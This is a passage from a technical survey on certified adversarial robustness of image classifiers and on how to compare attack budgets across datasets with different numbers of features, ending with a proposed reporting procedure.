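Another approach is to reduce the input's dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the input along them. As a simple illustration, suppose a classifier shrinks a photograph from 224 to 32 pixels per side by averaging 7×7 blocks. Averaging never enlarges an L-infinity change, so an L2 radius of 0.5 for the small picture guarantees an L-infinity radius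 of 2.3/255 for the original. Without shrinking, the same L2 radius would guarantee only 0.3/255. Shrinking also loses detail, which may reduce accuracy.

### Proofs that start from the L-infinity cube

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works directly with an L-infinity budget, with no conversion from L2. It gives each feature a range from ε below its value to ε above, then bounds every neuron's output, one layer at a time. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no attack within the budget can succeed.

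For a neuron in the first layer, IBP's range for the weighted sum is exact and extends ε‖w‖₁ to either side of the unperturbed value. Ranges in later layers are usually too wide because IBP ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both output the value of the same feature, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range from −2ε to 2ε.

These errors accumulate, so IBP can rarely certify an ordinary network. Researchers therefore use its bounds during training to produce networks that are easier to certify. The best recent methods combine this with adversarial training, then check the finished network with a slower verifier that splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust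 Teachers*, De Palma (2026) needed about 12 days to verify results on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with the L-infinity distance between the neuron's inputs and a stored list of numbers. If no input changes by more than ε, this distance can't change by more than ε, however many inputs there are. The same bound holds for every later layer and for the class scores. The prediction therefore can't change under such a perturbation if the highest score leads the next by more than 2ε, and checking this takes a single run of the network.

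According to *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), large enough L-infinity distance nets can approximate any function whose output never changes by more than the L-infinity change in its input. They are difficult to train because each distance depends only on the largest difference, so most entries of the gradient are zero. Researchers address this by using other Lp distances during training.

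### Certified accuracies in 2026

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*) and De Palma both train a network partly to imitate a "teacher" network that has already gone through adversarial training. Their main results use seven-layer convolutional networks with ReLUs. The table also includes SortNet, an older design whose scores, like those of the distance networks, can't change by more than the input does.

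| Pictures | Features | L-infinity budget | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 12,288 | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |
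| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1,000 classes | 12,288 | 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% |

Certified accuracy is lower in the rows with more features, but those datasets also have many more classes. The last two rows have the same d and budget, yet certified accuracy is twice as high in one as in the other. The table therefore can't show how d affects certified accuracy.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, direct proofs do far better than the 2019 smoothing results, which had already fallen to 14% at 6.9/255. At about 1/255 on ImageNet, smoothing does better. It certified 29% of full-size photographs in 2019, despite the division by √d, while De Palma certified 14% of the shrunken ones. Full-size photographs are easier to recognise, and smoothing can use much larger networks. These advantages seem to outweigh the √d penalty at this small budget.

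### Missing proofs and real vulnerability

The smoothing theorems show that some base classifier with the same vote share would fail just beyond the certified radius, not that the actual network would. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the base classifier's errors lie in a band around the input. The correct class wins only narrowly at the input, so the certified radius is almost zero. But no movement of the input makes the vote worse, so the smoothed classifier is right everywhere.

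Converting from L2 to L-infinity can also make the certified radius much too small. For a linear classifier, smoothing certifies the exact L2 distance to the boundary, and dividing it by √d gives an L-infinity radius that is too small by a factor of √d·‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. This factor is only about 1.25 with Gaussian weights, but it is 55 if the classifier uses a single feature out of 3,072.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives an example from a real network trained for L2 certificates on CIFAR-10. The network's certified accuracy is 42.5% at an L2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an L-infinity radius of just under 2/255. Under an L-infinity attack at 2/255, its accuracy is 68.8%. A stronger attack might narrow this gap, but much of it probably comes from the conversion.

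A model's true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 73.3% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test pictures within its ten-minute limit per picture. The network trained to imitate the teacher was slightly less accurate under attack, at 70.7%, but its certified accuracy was 64.4%. The teacher's 1.2% therefore mostly reflects the limits of the verifier.

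At 8/255, the network of Melis and colleagues has 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. The verifier misses almost no robust images, because known attacks already fool the network on nearly every image without a certificate.

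## How should attacks be compared across datasets of different dimensionality?

Published robustness results cover datasets with as few as five features and as many as hundreds of thousands. Comparing these results doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features, because the budgets also differ. The table converts the most common image budgets into other units, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 and ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

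| Dataset | Features (d) | Budget | Largest change to one feature | Largest per-feature distortion | Longest L2 change | Longest L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | L-infinity, 0.3 | 76.5/255 | 76.5/255 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 96 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L2, 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 28 |
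| ImageNet | 150,528 | L2, 3.0 | 255/255 | 2.0/255 | 3.0 | 1,164 |

From MNIST to ImageNet, the number of features d rises 192-fold and the L-infinity budget falls 19-fold. The maximum L2 length of a perturbation within that budget first falls and then rises. For the same images, L2 budgets also allow much shorter perturbations, measured in L2 length, than L-infinity budgets do. On CIFAR-10, a corner of the L-infinity cube is 3.5 times as far from the original image as the L2 budget allows.

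### Where the budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on MNIST in 2014. Three years later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and both values became standard. For ImageNet, *Fast is better than free* (2020) trained networks to resist budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and compared the results with those of *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which had made adversarial training on ImageNet practical.

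*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It took its budgets from earlier papers, on the principle that no change within the budget should alter the true label. That principle only sets an upper limit, and the choice of budget probably also depended on what defences could achieve. In *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023), an ImageNet network kept 34% accuracy when trained and attacked at 4/255 but only 13% at 8/255, which leaves little room to compare defences.

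L2 budgets do take account of d. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) describes 0.5 as a fairly standard value for CIFAR-10 and scales it roughly in proportion to √d for other datasets. ImageNet has 49 times as many features, so the rule gives 3.5, which the paper uses for a nine-class version of ImageNet. It uses 3 for the full dataset. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) scales less steeply, using 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on ImageNet, so the per-feature distortion falls from 4.6/255 to 3.3/255.

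These conventions have hardly changed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, where the budgets were still 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for ImageNet and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 on every dataset except TissueMNIST (greyscale tissue images), where it uses 3/255 to keep the changes invisible. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255 and repeats part of the analysis at 8/255. The larger budget slightly lowered the ordinary accuracy of the robust models, while the models trained only on non-robust features did better on some datasets and worse on others.

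RobustBench also compares ImageNet models that take images of different sizes. Croce and colleagues apply an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to all of them because it limits each feature separately. They accept that this makes the attacker's options "not fully comparable" and treat resolution as a design choice, like the network's architecture. This is sensible for ranking defences, since designers who choose larger inputs should be responsible for the effect on robustness. But two models on the same leaderboard can then face attacks of different L2 lengths.

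### Testing the yardsticks on cases with known answers

Features can be added to an image dataset without changing the task, for example by copying every pixel into a two-by-two block or by adding a blank border that doubles the number of pixels. A classifier that averages the copies or ignores the border is as good as the original classifier in every respect, so a fair measure for comparing attacks should give the same result as before.

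| Yardstick | Copied pixels | Blank border |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum L-infinity distortion | same | same |
| Minimum L2 distortion | doubles | same |
| Minimum per-feature distortion | same | falls by 29% |
| Minimum L2 distortion ÷ length of the input | same | same if the border is black, lower if it is grey |
| Minimum distortion ÷ distance between classes | same | same |
| Random change needed ÷ worst-case change needed | doubles | same |

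Only the L-infinity distortion and the distance between classes pass both tests, and each has other weaknesses.

**Equal L-infinity budgets** allow the same maximum change to each feature in every dataset. This works when the datasets contain the same pictures at different sizes, but not when they contain different kinds of data. A budget of 0.3 leaves MNIST digits readable because their pixels are nearly all black or white. The same budget on CIFAR-10 is about 76/255, and according to *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), changes above 30/255 already prevent a person from recognising the class of a CIFAR-10 picture. For tables, equal budgets mean little unless the columns are scaled the same way.

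**Equal per-feature distortion** holds the average change per feature fixed. The allowed L2 change therefore grows with d, and the attacker can apply all of the increase to the features that matter. In the border example, the L2 budget grows by 41%, and the attacker can use all of it without changing the border.

**Distortion relative to the length of the input** can be held constant across datasets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a constant ratio of perturbation to signal could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. However, the length of an input depends on which value counts as zero. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical digit has a length of about 9.4, and the longest change within the usual budget is 90% of that length. Swapping black and white raises the length to about 26, which makes the same change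 only a third of it, though the task is no harder or easier. Subtracting the average picture first would remove this problem.

**Damage relative to random noise** compares an attack with random changes of the same size. He et al. include Gaussian noise as a baseline in their benchmark of tabular attacks, which helps check that the damage comes from the attacker's choices. But the ratio of attack damage to noise damage is a misleading measure of vulnerability, because it can grow like √d when only the tolerance to noise has improved.

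### Distance between classes

One could also set the budget as a fraction of the distance between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. If the smallest such distance is s, some classifier labels all of those images correctly under any attack with a budget below s/2. The table compares the usual budgets with that limit.

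| Dataset | Features | Smallest distance between classes | Usual budget | Budget as a share of s/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.737 | 0.3 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.212 | 8/255 | 30% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 0.094 | 8/255 | 67% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 9 classes, 64 pixels per side | 12,288 | 0.180 | 4/255 | 17% |

(The paper itself used smaller budgets on two of these datasets, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.)

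By this measure, the MNIST budget is the most severe and the ImageNet budget the mildest. The number of features doesn't determine the distance between classes. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same number of features, but the classes in CIFAR-10 are more than twice as far apart.

The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, so it is fragile. To get the SVHN figure, the researchers had to remove three of 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. On Restricted ImageNet they set aside three duplicated pairs and two noisy pictures. A larger dataset also tends to contain a closer pair, so the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, probably has a smaller s than the nine-class version.

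The average distance is more stable but carries little information about the classes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with randomly assigned labels. The results for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet were just as close. In L-infinity, then, the average mostly reflects how far apart any two images are. The smallest distances did shrink under random labels, from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, so they carry some information about the classes.

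This measure seems most useful for ruling budgets out. If ε is above s/2, some errors may be unavoidable, and a comparison with another dataset would be unfair. If ε is well below s/2, the distance doesn't show how hard the task is.

### A ranking that reverses

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet depends heavily on the measure used. The CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* was 87.3% accurate without an attack and 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. For ImageNet, *Fast Propagation is Better* trained a separate ResNet-50 for each budget and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD. The damage percentages are the share of correct answers that the attack overturned, which was about 48% for the CIFAR-10 network.

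| What is compared | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same L-infinity budget, 8/255 | 48% | 75% | ImageNet |
| Similar L2 lengths: 1.7 on CIFAR-10 (8/255), 3.0 on ImageNet (2/255) | 48% | 29% | CIFAR-10 |

In the second row, the ImageNet perturbation is longer but still does less damage. Matching the lengths would require an ImageNet budget of about 1.1/255, which should do even less damage. The first row matches the attacks on per-feature distortion and, roughly, on budget relative to the distance between classes, since 8/255 is 30% of s/2 on CIFAR-10 and 35% on Restricted ImageNet.

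Neither row isolates the effect of d, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. But the 2026 study of resolution found the same reversal within a single set of pictures, so it isn't specific to these two datasets.

### What else differs between datasets

Bunzel's averages for RobustBench show how large the other differences can be. The last column uses a formula from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack equals accuracy without an attack times one minus the attack success rate.

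| Leaderboard | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 52% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 17% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of training images, so the number of features can't explain the 13-percentage-point difference between them. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many examples of each. ImageNet has 49 times as many features as CIFAR-10, but the difference between them is only 3 points because ImageNet's smaller budget and other differences offset any effect of the number of features.

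**Training data.** *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also compared accuracy under attack on training and test images. After adversarial training, the gap was 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, but 8 points on Restricted ImageNet, which has about 258,000. The budget on Restricted ImageNet was only a sixth as large, which must account for part of the difference. Still, most of the damage on CIFAR-10 came from a failure to generalise. A network of the same design reached 99.99% accuracy under attack when the test images were added to its training data. The training method matters too. On SVHN, adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised one network's accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%.

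**Accuracy without an attack.** Even a success rate that counts only initially correct answers leaves out the accuracy lost by adding a defence. Bunzel estimates this loss by comparing each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss is 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Together, defence and attack remove about 44% of the ordinary models' correct answers on CIFAR-10, 43% on ImageNet and 62% on CIFAR-100. By this measure, the small difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet almost disappears.

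In *Fast Propagation is Better*, increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy from 20.9% to 13.4% at 8/255, but only from 49.0% to 48.9% at 2/255. An attack with too few steps therefore underestimates the damage mainly at large budgets. The length of each step also matters, especially if the L2 budget grows with √d. According to its table of settings, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* trained its Restricted ImageNet model against attacks with a budget of 3.5 but only seven steps of length 0.1. Unless those attacks began at a random point, they could move an input by at most 0.7, a fifth of the budget. RobustBench avoids these problems by using AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and needs no manual choice of step size. When Croce and colleagues repeated it with four random seeds on four models, accuracy varied by less than 0.02 percentage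 points.

**Queries.** Some attackers can't see the gradient and have to estimate it from the model's outputs. The simplest method changes each of the d features in turn, which takes d + 1 queries per estimate: 785 on MNIST, 3,073 on CIFAR-10 and 150,529 on ImageNet. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker gets 12 estimates on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and less than a tenth of one on ImageNet. The larger input then looks safer because the attacker runs out of queries, even if the harmful changes are just as small. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* counts an attack as successful only if it stays within both a perturbation budget and a query budget. Attackers who search only smooth patterns need fewer queries, so the number doesn't have to grow in proportion to d.

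### A procedure for reporting

No single measure works for every comparison, so the best researchers can do is report enough information for readers to apply their own. The following steps would address most of the problems above.

1. State the number of features, their range or scaling, and whether the attacker changes the input before or after resizing and other preparation.
2. Plot the attack success rate against ε, from zero up to the budget at which nearly every attack succeeds. Give the accuracy without an attack next to the curve.
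3. Do this for both L-infinity and L2. For L2, show the total length and the per-feature distortion.
4. Report the minimum distortion that is enough for 50% and for 90% of inputs.
5. Add a curve for random noise of the same size.
6. Increase the number of attack steps until the curves stop moving. For attacks that rely on queries, also plot success against the number of queries.
7. Vary d within one dataset.

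The second step matters because a single budget can hide nearly all of the difference between two networks. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an undefended MNIST network was 92% accurate at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, 75% at 0.05 and 13% at 0.09. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is far above the range in which two such networks could differ in accuracy.

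*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* summarises the curve by the area under it. This is convenient for ranking defences on one dataset, but it requires an upper limit for ε. The paper uses both 16/255, above which it treats the changes as visible, and 30/255. The area can also hide a crossing between two curves. Minimum distortions require no limit, and they can be used to choose ε from a desired accuracy under attack, a problem that *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* leaves for future work.

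For the last step, the resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is a good model, partly because it split the images into the same training and test sets at every size. Two additions would sharpen the test. The first is to compute success rates only on images that the networks for every size classify correctly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses a similar rule, testing every attack on a given model with the same correctly classified images.

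The second addition is a set of small pictures enlarged by copying their pixels, for example from 64 to 256 pixels per side. The enlarged pictures have more features than the originals but no more detail, so comparing the two shows the effect of d. Genuine 256-pixel pictures have the same number of features as the enlarged ones but more detail, so comparing those two shows the effect of the extra information. For a table, the equivalent is to add copies of existing columns and, separately, new columns in random order.

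A single number can then summarise the trend. If the minimum L2 distortion grows roughly like dᵃ, the per-feature distortion grows like d^(a − 1/2), and the exponent a determines which budgets become more harmful:

| Exponent a | Fixed L2 budget, as d grows | Fixed per-feature distortion, as d grows |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | more damage | more damage |
| between 0 and 1/2 | less damage | more damage |
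| above 1/2 | less damage | less damage |

If L2 distortion scales as a power of d, the exponent is 1/2 for an ideal classifier of copied pixels and 0 under the √d rule for random networks. The distortions that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report for 64 and 400 pixels per side give exponents on Food-30 of about 0.27 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and between 0.05 and 0.22 for the three undefended convolutional networks. For the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the exponent is about −0.17. The exponent for minimum L-infinity distortion has to be estimated separately, because the L2 results limit it only loosely. A fixed L-infinity budget does more damage as d grows if this exponent is negative, and less if it is positive.
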